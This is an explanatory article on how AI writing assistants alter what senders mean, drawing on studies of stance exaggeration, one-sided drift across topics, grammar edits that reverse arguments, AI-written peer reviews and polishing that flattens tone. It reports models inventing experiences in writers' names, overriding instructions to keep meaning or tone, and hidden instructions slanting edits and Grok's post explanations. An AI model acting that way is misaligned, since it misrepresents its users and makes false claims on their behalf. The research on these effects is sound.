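The AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem more extreme. This effect was strongest when the model worked from bullet points, so giving it a few of the writer's reasons doesn't prevent exaggeration. In a follow-up study that used only bullet points, the effect was 7.4 points out of 100. So human readers do notice some exaggeration, although the nine people in Liu and colleagues' study found none in the "Disagree" arguments.

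Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that the impressions were less accurate when the writers had used AI. This suggests that AI's stronger wording was not generally correcting paragraphs that understated what the writers thought.

The follow-up study also tried two remedies. One was a 113-word addition to the prompt, stating that AI makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and instructing the model not to distort their stance. It did not reduce the effect by a statistically significant amount. The other was reranking, in which the model writes several candidate paragraphs and software picks one. Röttger and colleagues trained one model to predict how extreme readers would find each candidate, and another to predict, from the bullet points, how extreme they would find the writer's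 own paragraph. The software then chose the candidate whose predicted extremeness was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph.

Reranking cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. It also made the drafts less popular with writers, who strictly favoured the AI paragraph over their own in 48.8% of choices, down from 58.9%. Readers tend to find writers who express extreme opinions more confident and clearer, and writers like to seem confident and clear, so reducing the exaggeration may remove some of what they liked about the drafts.

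In both studies, telling a model to preserve the sender's stance achieved little by itself. The larger gains came with extra computation, used to reason about the draft or to produce several drafts and compare them. Röttger and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may follow such an instruction better, but GPT-5.4's small gains from reflection alone are not encouraging.

### Drift towards one side

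Exaggeration makes supporters and opponents sound further apart, but a model can also shift both groups' messages in the same direction. *IssueBench* (2025), which presents 2.49 million realistic writing requests for testing models, defines "issue bias" as a consistent tendency to express one stance on an issue. Such a bias may affect how a model expresses the opinions of people who have already made up their minds.

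Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine models short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics. In the drafting task, the models turned a one-sentence argument into a social media post. In the improving task, they polished an existing post or made it more engaging. Both tasks included an instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*, reports that in September 2026 LinkedIn dropped a similar improvement tool and introduced a proofreader.

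Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the changes with five classifiers that score a text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They defined bias as the average change in score from the original to the model's version. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), which summarises the first version of the study, reports that different models tended to shift texts in the same direction. The shifts were in favour of gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

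The main analysis leaves out texts that changed sides altogether, but the revised paper's appendix counts them. These are the rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the newer model, and Google's older Gemma 3 12B:

| Topic and task | Luna: for → against | Luna: against → for | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Improving** | | | | |
| Abortion | 0.9% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 16.6% |
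| Acknowledging climate change | 0.6% | 14.9% | 6.4% | 56.7% |
| Atheism | 1.5% | 3.6% | 19.3% | 1.3% |
| Donald Trump | 2.7% | 3.6% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Feminism | 0.9% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 60.8% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 11.7% |
| **Drafting** | | | | |
| Abortion | 2.2% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 43.5% |
| Cloning | 3.8% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Death penalty | 11.2% | 1.6% | 21.8% | 0.3% |
| Gun control | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.2% | 31.6% |
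| Marijuana legalisation | 1.2% | 14.8% | 1.3% | 26.0% |
| Minimum wage | 1.2% | 8.2% | 1.8% | 10.2% |
| Nuclear energy | 1.6% | 10.8% | 0.5% | 27.3% |
| School uniforms | 3.6% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 7.3% |

Luna flipped far fewer opinions than Gemma on most topics, but its errors were lopsided. It turned 18.8% of posts against feminism into posts in favour, but only 0.9% of posts in favour into posts against. The direction of the errors also varies by model. Gemma often turned atheist posts into religious ones, while Luna seldom did and more often made the opposite change.

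The revision also changes the result for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models. The May version, described by Price (2026) in *AI writing tools don't always preserve meaning*, tested only four models and found Qwen3-8B largely neutral. In the revised paper, it turned 30% of posts against feminism into supportive ones and 1.3% of supportive posts into opposing ones.

Some of these flips are probably the classifiers' mistakes. They labelled only about 82% of the human-written texts on feminism and gun control correctly, and no person checked how the edited posts read. But others are unmistakable. A sarcastic post about ice cracking in summer was tagged "#climatechangehoax". A model from the French company Mistral turned it into an alarmed post about thinning Arctic ice, tagged "#ClimateAction". Another post asked whether the country was desperate enough to consider a woman over 60 as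 president, and an Alibaba model rewrote it to praise her experience.

Political bias may not explain the whole pattern. Luna flipped a larger share of texts towards "for" than towards "against" in 13 of the table's 14 rows, including those for Donald Trump and nuclear energy. A model that makes everything sound more positive would produce a similar result, because positive language about a topic tends to read as support. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models recast essays about self-driving cars in more positive terms. If this explanation is right, drafting would reverse the opinions of senders who oppose something more often than those of senders who support it, whatever their politics.

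When Tsirtsis and colleagues told the language model Gemma in its hidden instructions that it supported liberal or conservative views, its edits shifted toward those views, most clearly in posts about Clinton and Trump. A company that puts a writing tool on its platform controls those instructions, and the sender normally can't see them.

Hidden instructions can also slant how a chatbot explains a published post to readers, even when the post says what its sender meant. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the "Explain this post" button on the social network X, which uses the chatbot Grok, and collected 1,170 of Grok's statements about 78 posts on abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the statements supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. The imbalance was no longer statistically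 significant once the researchers removed an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary". The posts dated from 2016 and covered a single topic, so the result may not apply to the feature as a whole.

### Why a small lean adds up

If a post overstates the worker's support for the swap rule, it makes little difference to that worker whether the error is random or part of a pattern. The distinction matters across many senders, because random errors largely cancel out and errors in one direction don't.

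Suppose 10,000 people each publish a post, and a model randomly shifts the opinion in each one by about 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. The error in the average opinion will typically be about 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001. If the model instead moves every post 0.03 towards "for", the average moves by 0.03 however many people post. This consistent shift is smaller than the typical random error in a single post, but it changes the average about thirty times as much.

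If a model exaggerates supporters' and opponents' views equally, the average opinion in an evenly divided group stays the same, but each side looks more extreme to the other.

A lean can also grow as people respond to one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by giving each person a stubbornness λ, the weight they put on their original opinion. The remaining weight, 1 − λ, goes to the opinions they read. In the simplest version, a model edits every post and moves its opinion a fraction 1 − m of the way towards a point the model favours. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the eventual shift in average opinion is the shift from one round of editing multiplied by

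(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, so a lean of 0.03 eventually moves the average by about 0.057. People read the shifted posts, move slightly, and write from their new position, and the model shifts those posts too. The process levels off because people stay partly attached to their original opinions. If they are less stubborn, with λ = 0.1, the multiplier rises to about 4.7.

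Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, in which 60% passed their posts through Gemma. The average opinion on abortion moved in the direction of Gemma's bias by up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. The effect was strongest when users were not very stubborn, opinion was almost evenly divided, and Gemma's bias favoured the smaller side.

The network was real, but the opinions and the responses to them were simulated. The 8.9 figure is also the most extreme result. The simulation assumes that users who adopt the tool apply it to every post and that they all use the same model, but in practice people use different models, and some lean in different directions, as Luna and Gemma do on atheism. Röttger and colleagues provide some evidence for the step in which readers change their minds. In an experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved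 opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points for the paragraphs that most distorted readers' impressions of the writer and was not significant for those that distorted them least. Readers saw each paragraph only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts or builds up over months of reading edited posts.

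## How an edit can change an argument

The worker who mildly supports the rule against shift swaps could write the reply to the manager without help and ask a chatbot only to fix the grammar. The model would then start from a complete text that already contains the worker's stance, reasons and hedges. Abdulhai and colleagues tested models on such texts and found that even an edit for grammar could change the argument.

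### Eighty-six essays, five instructions

In *ArgRewrite V.2*, Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues (2022) published the 86 students' essays on self-driving cars for research on how people revise. The students wrote opinion pieces suitable for a local newspaper. Before revising, they read the expert's comments on their claims, evidence, reasoning and choice of words.

Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, which they label version 3.5 in some places and 4.5 in others. They used five instructions, each with and without the expert's comments.

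| Label in the paper | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length |
| General | Revise the essay |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth |

The prompt labeled "minimal" was a request for a rewrite, with no instruction to keep changes minimal, so only the grammar prompt tests a light edit.

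### How far the essays moved

Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings to measure changes in content. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and texts with similar content usually get similar numbers. An essay's "semantic shift" is the distance between its embeddings before and after editing. The students' own revisions produced small shifts in many directions. The models' revisions produced larger shifts, mostly in the same direction, and moved the essays into a region where no student's essay had been.

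The size of the edit depended heavily on the instruction. Without the expert's comments, GPT-5 mini's "minimal" rewrites moved the essays by 0.240 and its grammar edits by 0.051. The figures for Gemini were 0.347 and 0.039. A sender who asks for grammar corrections therefore gets a much lighter edit than one who asks for a "minimal" rewrite, although the paper's summary emphasises that both change the text.

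To measure how many words an edit replaced, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The result is 0 if both texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. If an edit changes "Sorry, no" to "Sorry, yes", the shared word adds nothing and each of the other two adds 0.25, so the divergence is 0.5. Changing "Sorry, no" to "Apologies, no" also gives 0.5, even though the answer stays the same. The divergence measures how much of the writer's vocabulary an edit keeps, but not whether the edit preserves the meaning.

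The researchers also counted parts of speech, and used a standard word list to count words associated with emotions. These are the results for general revisions:

| Measure | Students' revisions | Models' revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | About 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.476 on average for Claude, higher for GPT-5 mini |
| Pronouns | Usually changed by less than 5% | 40% to 60% fewer |
| Adjectives | Usually changed by less than 5% | 57% to 90% more |
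| Positive words | Usually changed by less than 5% | 37% to 54% more |
| Negative words | Usually changed by less than 5% | 24% to 38% more |

The "minimal" prompt led Claude to replace more words than the general one did, with an average of 0.570, presumably because it said "rewrite".

The drop in pronouns fits the paper's examples, in which models cut first-person passages and jokes. One student compared self-driving cars to something out of *Back to the Future*, and Gemini's expansion replaced the comparison with a remark about futuristic fantasies becoming reality. The emotion counts are harder to interpret, because a word list scores "safe" as positive even in "not safe".

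### One grammar edit, clause by clause

An example from the paper shows a change these measures could easily miss. A student ended an essay by doubting that America was ready for self-driving cars, and Claude edited the passage for grammar.

| Part of the argument | Student | Claude's grammar edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transition | "would cause lingering tension" | "would cause tension and last until production costs are reduced" | Adds a claim about costs |
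| The reason | "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | Reverses the comparison |
| The hedge | "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | Makes the conclusion firmer |
| The condition | None | "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages" | Takes the advantages for granted |

No grammatical mistake in the student's passage required these changes. The student argued that the advantages were no greater than the disadvantages, which supports waiting. The edit reversed the comparison, so the disadvantages are now no greater than the advantages, which supports going ahead. Yet the conclusion is still that America is not ready, stated more confidently than in the original.

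The model may have introduced the reversal when it replaced the informal words "perks" and "cons" with "benefits" and "drawbacks". A reader who skims to the conclusion will get the student's position right, but one who follows the reasoning will think the student is confused. The edit would pass a test that checks only which side a text takes, like the one Liu and colleagues used.

The worker could have the same problem. If the reply to the manager says that the convenience of late swaps doesn't outweigh the trouble they cause, an edit that reverses the comparison gives the manager a reason to reject the rule. The worker might still approve the edited reply, because its last sentence supports the rule and its grammar is better.

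### One essay under five instructions

The paper's appendix includes three essays with GPT-5 mini's edits under all five instructions. In one, a student describes how a roommate's friends crashed their car on the way to a birthday celebration, weighs the arguments, and ends with a personal preference.

| Version | Position on self-driving cars |
|---|---|
| First draft | The student is wary and wouldn't buy one |
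| Student's own revision | Society should not popularise them, and the student wouldn't buy one |
| Grammar | The student is wary and wouldn't buy one |
| "Minimal" | The student is wary and wouldn't buy one |
| General | Society should adopt them cautiously, in phases, and the student wouldn't buy one now |
| Completion | The student supports regulated deployment, but would buy one only once it is reliable |
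| Expansion | The student supports regulated deployment, but would buy one only once safeguards exist |

The student's own revision made the argument more hostile to self-driving cars. With the three heavier instructions, the model turned the same draft into a case for introducing them carefully. The grammar edit preserved the student's original position better than the student's revision did. People often revise because they have changed their minds or worked out what they think, so a writer's second draft is an odd standard for judging whether an edit preserves meaning.

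The model also invented experiences for the student. Its "minimal" version includes the claim that the accident "has haunted me", which is not in the draft. In the expansion, the student remembers the trip itself, "laughing, distracted, in a rush", although the student was not in the car. Like the family commitment in the reply to Priya, these are false statements in the sender's name, but this time the sender had given the model a full text.

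GPT-5 mini's grammar edits changed the other two essays more. One student wrote that tests in several states were "proving" that self-driving cars create more danger than their convenience is worth. In the edited version, the tests "suggest" that the cars "may" do so. This is arguably more accurate, but the student did not express that doubt. The student also concluded that time and energy would be better spent on ordinary cars and driver education. The edit keeps that advice but adds that society should continue "cautious, well-regulated testing of autonomous technologies". The third student, who favoured self-driving cars, predicted that traffic accidents could eventually cease. The edit weakened this to a prediction that accidents could become substantially fewer and less severe.

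Abdulhai and colleagues write that models often changed the writer's conclusion, even under the lighter instructions. They give examples but no count, so it is still unknown how often a grammar request changes an argument. They also describe a general drift towards supporting self-driving cars, but all five edits of the sceptical essay kept its opposition to replacing human drivers any time soon.

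### The expert's comments and the choice of models

Some of these changes may have come from the expert's comments. In the grammar edit of the third essay, the model added worries about hacking, liability and lost jobs. The student's own revision also added reasons people might oppose self-driving cars, which suggests the expert had asked for them. If a model receives comments on the argument along with a request to fix the grammar, it is unclear which it should follow.

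The measurements are consistent with this explanation. Measured with a second embedding model, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.013 without the comments and 0.042 with them, and Gemini's moved them by 0.012 and 0.033. The comments roughly tripled the effect of a supposedly light edit. Someone who pastes in a manager's remarks along with a draft and asks for a grammar check could get changes to the content for the same reason.

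The comments can't fully explain the large shifts under the other instructions, because the students read the same comments and changed much less. However, a small change may only mean that a student ignored good advice. One student's second draft is mostly the first draft with paragraph breaks and a new ending.

Distances between embeddings also measure changes in meaning imperfectly. Swapping the perks and the cons changes only a few words in a long essay, so it may barely move the embedding, while cutting an anecdote may move it a lot and leave the argument intact. The paper's plots then reduce each embedding to two dimensions, chosen to show as much of the variation between the texts as possible. If the models' edits cause most of that variation, the plots will show the movement from those edits well but hide some of the movement from the students' edits.

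All three are cheaper models that newer ones have since surpassed. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested five frontier models on a related task, repairing programs that were already nearly correct. It examined 530 repairs that worked but changed far more of the program than necessary. The models often replaced whole parts of a program or added defensive checks, as if someone had asked for more robust code. Explicitly telling them to preserve the original helped. If this carries over to prose, "correct the grammar and change nothing else" should be safer than "revise this for grammar".

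Developers could also train models to edit more lightly. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to improve arguments with edits like those a person would make. Native English speakers compared three systems and rated this model's edits highest for similarity to the original and for human-likeness, though the raters agreed with one another only weakly.

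### Asking for text or asking for advice

The essay edits show what models do with fixed prompts. Abdulhai and colleagues based those prompts on their first study, in which 100 people wrote an essay on money and happiness. Of these, 55 could use a chatbot however they liked, and 45 had no chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and all the participants were native English speakers living in the United States.

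The researchers divided the 55 people by how they had used the chatbot. Twenty-eight said that it had generated less than 40% of their text, and their chat transcripts confirmed this. These people mostly asked for information or advice, or didn't use the chatbot for their essays at all. The other 27 were heavy users, who had the chatbot write much of the essay.

Heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to be neutral than the control group's. This increase is relative, so if 30 out of 100 essays in the control group had been neutral, about 51 out of 100 essays by heavy users would have been. The paper's introduction describes this as a "70% change in the argumentative stance of essays", which could give the false impression that seven in ten essays changed sides.

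Heavy users were about as satisfied as the control group despite the loss of their own voice, but they also found their essays less creative and did not find the writing significantly easier. People who used the chatbot for advice gave ratings similar to the control group's, and their essays had similar embeddings.

Asking for advice can still affect the wording. One person submitted a draft for comments, and the final essay opens with a sentence the model suggested. Another asked how money leads to happiness and built an essay around the arguments in the answer. A third submitted a finished draft, received a page of agreement and elaboration, and resubmitted the draft unchanged. Each person still decided what to include and wrote most of the text.

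Abdulhai and colleagues infer from the neutral essays that the model failed to convey what heavy users really thought. But they didn't ask participants for their opinion about money before the writing began. One heavy user asked for a thesis that money is necessary for basic needs but can't by itself bring true happiness. If that was the person's opinion, the model conveyed it faithfully.

The transcript allows another explanation. Before choosing the thesis, this person had asked the model for ideas, and its list included the point that money matters less once people have met their basic needs. The essay's ending, about universal basic income and automation, also came from the list. The person may have adopted an opinion from the list, or the model may have put into words one they already held.

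The paper's measure of neutrality is also debatable. GPT-4o classified each essay as for, against or neutral. Someone can firmly believe that money is necessary but not sufficient for happiness, and a classifier may still label this view neutral because it is neither a yes nor a no. The paper used only one essay question, so it is hard to know whether heavy users would be equally neutral on a question that is easier to answer plainly, such as whether to ban late shift swaps.

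Heavy users also chose to rely on the chatbot, and people with no firm opinion might be more likely to let a model write for them. If that were the whole explanation, the 55 people with a chatbot would be no more neutral overall than the control group, and the 28 lighter users would have to be less neutral to balance the heavy users. If instead the lighter users were neutral exactly as often as the control group, the 55 would together be about 34% more likely to write a neutral essay:

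(28 × 1 + 27 × 1.689) / 55 ≈ 1.34

Comparing all 55 with all 45 would be the fairer test of the effect of chatbot access, because random assignment formed those two groups.

A conference version of the study, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, had 50 users and reported the same loss of voice and creativity. It comes from the same project, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Reviews of scientific papers

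To test whether people take more care when their professional judgement is at stake, Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Reviewers score one another's papers and explain the scores in writing. The AI-detection software Pangram had classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers with one review classified as AI-generated and one not, for a total of 18,000 reviews. They then used a model to pick out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review.

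The table shows the share of reviews that mentioned each point, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Point | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17.3% | 11.7% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 13.9% | 5.8% |
| Writing and presentation, as a weakness | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| Generalisation, as a weakness | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 1.9% | 4.4% |
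| Novelty, as a strength | 16.9% | 16.0% |

The AI-written reviews focused less on how well authors had explained their work and more on whether the results would hold in other settings or at a larger scale. The paper's most striking percentage is that AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility as a strength, but this was a rise from about 2% of reviews to 4%.

Scores averaged 4.43 in the AI-written reviews and 4.13 in the human-written ones, on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference of 0.30 is about 7%, although the paper calls it 10% in one place and "a full point" in its abstract.

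We can't tell from these results whether the model changed the reviewers' opinions, because we have no record of what each reviewer thought before the model wrote anything. Both reviews in a pair concern the same paper, so differences in paper quality can't explain the results, but the reviewers are different people. Those who let a model write for them may have been busier, less expert, or less inclined to criticise someone else's English. Some may have chosen a score and a few criticisms themselves and had the model expand them.

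The labels are uncertain too. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite a test in which five detectors often classified reviews as AI-written when people had written them and a model had polished them. Abdulhai and colleagues also say that ICLR banned AI-generated reviews, so reviewers had every reason to hide their use of AI and make sure the reviews reflected their views. But Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, list ICLR 2026 among the conferences that allowed reviewers to write with a language model. If they are right, reviewers had less reason to take such care.

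Baumann and colleagues analysed all 75,800 ICLR reviews and found that the fully AI-generated ones resembled one another slightly more than the rest did. They also had GPT and Claude review 60 papers without a human reviewer. GPT's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude's 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. The AI-written reviews submitted to ICLR averaged only 4.43, which suggests that many reviewers set the score themselves, even if a model wrote the explanation.

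Scores from human-written reviews also predicted the conference's decisions better than scores from AI-written reviews did. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average score about 82% of the time using human-written reviews and about 71% of the time using AI-written ones. Part of this gap may be because papers had about four reviews each, mostly human-written, and an average of several scores is more reliable than one score.

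Kim and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference. They assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews, but not for judging the papers. Average scores were 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5% respectively. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

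The experiment compared policies that many reviewers broke, so these results may not contradict the finding that AI-written reviews give higher scores. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a forbidden way. Pangram classified 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy. If AI-written text raised scores by the 0.30 points seen at ICLR, a 15-percentage-point difference in its use would raise the average by only about 0.05 points.

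The experiment is more reassuring about polishing, the most common use that reviewers reported. Allowing polishing made no visible difference to their verdicts. But reviewers choose their scores separately from the text, so a score could stay the same even if polishing reversed one of the reasons given for it.

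## What polishing does to tone, emphasis and hedges

A polished message can keep every claim and reason the sender wrote and still give the recipient the wrong idea of what matters most. Suppose the worker writes this reply to Priya and asks a chatbot to polish it:

> Can't do Friday!! I've done six shifts already and I'm bloody exhausted. Ask Tom TODAY, he might be free.

A model might return:

> Hi Priya, thank you for thinking of me. I've already worked six shifts this week and I'm feeling quite tired, so I'm afraid I won't be able to cover Friday. Tom is free, so it may be worth asking him when you get a chance.

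The refusal and the six shifts are still there, but Priya would probably respond differently.

| Feature | Worker's wording | Polished wording | What Priya might do or think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Refusal first | Refusal after thanks and a reason | Treat the refusal as one point among several |
| Intensifiers and profanity | "bloody exhausted" | "quite tired" | Think her colleague could manage one more shift |
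| Capitals and punctuation | "Friday!!", "TODAY" | Only commas and full stops | Assume that nothing is urgent |
| Deadline | "TODAY" | "when you get a chance" | Ask Tom tomorrow |
| Hedge | "he might be free" | "Tom is free" | Stop looking for anyone else |
| Length | 19 words | 45 words | Skim it and miss the part about Tom |

The worker cares most that Priya asks Tom today, so "today" is in capitals. The polished version mentions Tom last, in the same even tone as the thanks. It also makes the exhaustion sound milder and Tom's availability sound more certain.

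### Measuring what a reader can still tell

*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) measures how well a reader can judge a sender's state, such as anger, from a polished message. Its method, MEZZO, treats polishing as a channel that may weaken the signal it carries. A sender writes a message, a polisher rewrites it, and a reader estimates the sender's state from the result. Comparing this estimate with one from the original message shows how much information the polisher removed.

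Counting changed words can't show whether editing hides something about the sender. Correcting typos and deleting insults both make messages more alike, but only deleting insults hides who was hostile.

Chen and Chen used 33,841 messages, including tweets, online comments, requests and reactions to news stories. People had already rated the messages for one or more of six social signals, which are cues that readers use to judge a sender's state: emotion intensity, politeness, toxicity, irony, empathy and distress. Chen and Chen also measured topic and whether the sentiment was positive or negative as controls, since polishing shouldn't affect them.

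Four open-weight models polished the messages: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The main request was "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." The readers were also models, which Chen and Chen had trained on unpolished messages to predict the human ratings.

They call the share of a signal that survives its retention:

retention = corr(ρ(Π(m)), s) / corr(ρ(m), s)

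Here m is the original message, Π(m) the polished version, ρ the reader's estimate and s the human rating. The correlation, corr, is 1 if the reader ranks the messages in the same order as the human raters and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Irony and the controls are categories, so they use other measures of accuracy. For toxicity, the correlation was 0.830 on the original messages and 0.345 after Llama polished them, so retention was 0.345/0.830, or about 42%.

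Qwen3-14B polished the messages most lightly and Llama most heavily. The table also includes back-translation, in which software translates a message into German and back. This changes the wording but isn't meant to improve it.

| Signal | Qwen3-14B (10% of words changed) | Llama (36%) | Back-translation (21%) | Points lost per tenth of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 94% | 42% | 92% | 9.7 |
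| Politeness | 97% | 67% | 89% | 7.8 |
| Emotion intensity | 98% | 93% | 93% | 2.5 |
| Distress | 101% | 86% | 98% | 2.1 |
| Irony | 101% | 101% | 97% | Under 1 |
| Empathy | 105% | 95% | 100% | Under 1 |
| Sentiment (control) | 100% | 100% | 99% | Under 1 |
| Topic (control) | 99% | 98% | 98% | Under 1 |

A figure above 100% means the reader did slightly better on the polished messages. The last column comes from a line fitted to 14 combinations of polisher and request.

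The fitted line is only a rough guide, because retention depends on which words a model changes as well as how many. From the average editing rates in the table, the line predicts that Llama would retain 65% of the toxicity signal and back-translation 80%, but they actually retained 42% and 92%. Part of the gap may arise because the line uses a separate editing rate for each signal. But back-translation changed twice as many words as Qwen3-14B and kept almost as much of the toxicity signal, so rewording alone doesn't explain Llama's losses.

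### Why the strongest messages change most

Audio engineers use a compressor to make the loud parts of a recording quieter while leaving the quiet parts mostly alone. Chen and Chen describe polishing in the same way, with a compression curve:

h ≈ a + β₋ min(g − τ, 0) + β₊ max(g − τ, 0)

In this formula, g is the reader's average estimate for original messages at a given level of the signal, h is the average for the same messages after polishing, and a is a constant. The curve bends at τ, with a slope of β₋ below that point and β₊ above it. A slope of 1 preserves the differences between messages, and a slope of 0 removes them.

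For toxicity under Llama, the slope was 0.59 below the bend and 0.06 above it. Two mildly toxic messages one unit apart would therefore be 0.59 units apart after polishing, but two very toxic ones would be only 0.06 apart. In one pair of comments, the reader scored the originals 0.33 and 0.93 for toxicity and the polished versions 0.04 and 0.01, so the more hostile writer now seemed slightly less hostile than the other.

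Not every signal became weaker. These are the average changes in the reader's estimates under Llama, in standard deviations of the human ratings:

| Signal | Mildest fifth of messages | Strongest fifth of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.16 lower | 1.88 lower |
| Rudeness | 0.22 lower | 0.70 lower |
| Distress | 0.61 higher | 0.27 higher |
| Empathy | 0.32 higher | 0.22 higher |

Llama made calm senders sound more upset, which is consistent with the extra emotional words that Abdulhai and colleagues found in edited essays. Llama retained 93% of the signal for emotion intensity, so Chen and Chen's figures don't support their suggestion that polishing erases the difference between a calm writer and a furious one. The main loss was of hostility and rudeness.

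Llama's deletions help to explain why. It removed repeated punctuation from 84% of the messages that had any, profanity from 82%, exclamation marks from 71% and intensifiers from 65%, but first-person pronouns from only 5%. People use the features it often deleted to show how strongly they feel, though style guides treat most of them as excess. Llama would likely have deleted the worker's "!!" and "bloody". Qwen3-14B deleted far less, removing profanity from 26% of messages and exclamation marks from 8%.

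### What a reader can learn to correct

If Priya knows that her colleague polishes every text, she might learn to read "quite tired" as "exhausted". This would work if polishing made every message milder by the same amount, a change that Chen and Chen call a shift. But in a collapse, "a bit tired", "exhausted" and "about to collapse" all become "quite tired", and no rule for interpreting that phrase would let Priya work out which one her colleague wrote.

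To separate the two, Chen and Chen trained new readers on polished messages. For toxicity under Llama, this raised the correlation with the human ratings from 0.345 to 0.533, compared with 0.830 for the original reader on original text. The new reader therefore recovered

(0.533 − 0.345) / (0.830 − 0.345) ≈ 39%

of what polishing had cost. For politeness it recovered 54%. Simply knowing about the polishing helped much less. When the researchers told a general-purpose language model that a message had been through an AI writing assistant and asked it to judge the original writer, it recovered only 6% of its own loss on toxicity.

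Chen and Chen treat the remaining 61% as collapse, but it is only what one type of reader failed to recover after training on at most 4,000 messages per signal. A better reader might find cues that this one missed. Priya also has information that isn't in the text, such as the rota showing six shifts, so she could sometimes work out what two identical messages mean.

### Asking a model to keep the tone

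A sender could ask the model to polish the message but preserve the writer's exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity. Chen and Chen compared this request with three others.

| Request | Qwen3-14B: words changed | Toxicity kept | Politeness kept | Llama: words changed | Toxicity kept | Politeness kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only the grammar | 3% | 100% | 99% | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| Polish | 10% | 94% | 97% | 36% | 42% | 67% |
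| Polish, keep the exact tone | 2% | 100% | 99% | 37% | 64% | 74% |
| Make it more professional | 29% | 60% | 81% | 63% | 28% | 42% |

Qwen3-14B kept the tone by barely polishing, changing even fewer words than when it corrected grammar. Llama rewrote as much as before, so Chen and Chen say that it largely ignored the request. But the share of the toxicity signal it kept rose from 42% to 64%, more than a third of the way to full retention, so it must have chosen its changes somewhat differently.

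"Fix only the grammar" was the safer request for a sender who wants a tidier message with the same force, since both models kept at least 98% of the toxicity and politeness signals. Even a grammar request can change an argument, as it did in some of the edited student essays, but it hardly affected the tone of these short messages.

All four polishers are small models, and Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024. Larger models don't necessarily edit more lightly. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories. The study tracked 13 features of style, such as contractions, commas and word length. When asked only to improve the story, GPT-5.4 changed these features by an average of 0.60 standard deviations, Claude by 1.29 and Gemini by 1.45.

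When van Nuenen asked the three models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone, the average change fell by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. Most features still moved in the same direction. The request limited what the models added more than what they removed. It roughly halved the increase in emotional words and in word length, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%. If models edit short messages the way they edit stories, asking a chatbot to keep the worker's tone might prevent the effusive thanks more reliably than it preserves the "TODAY".

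### When the sender wants the anger gone

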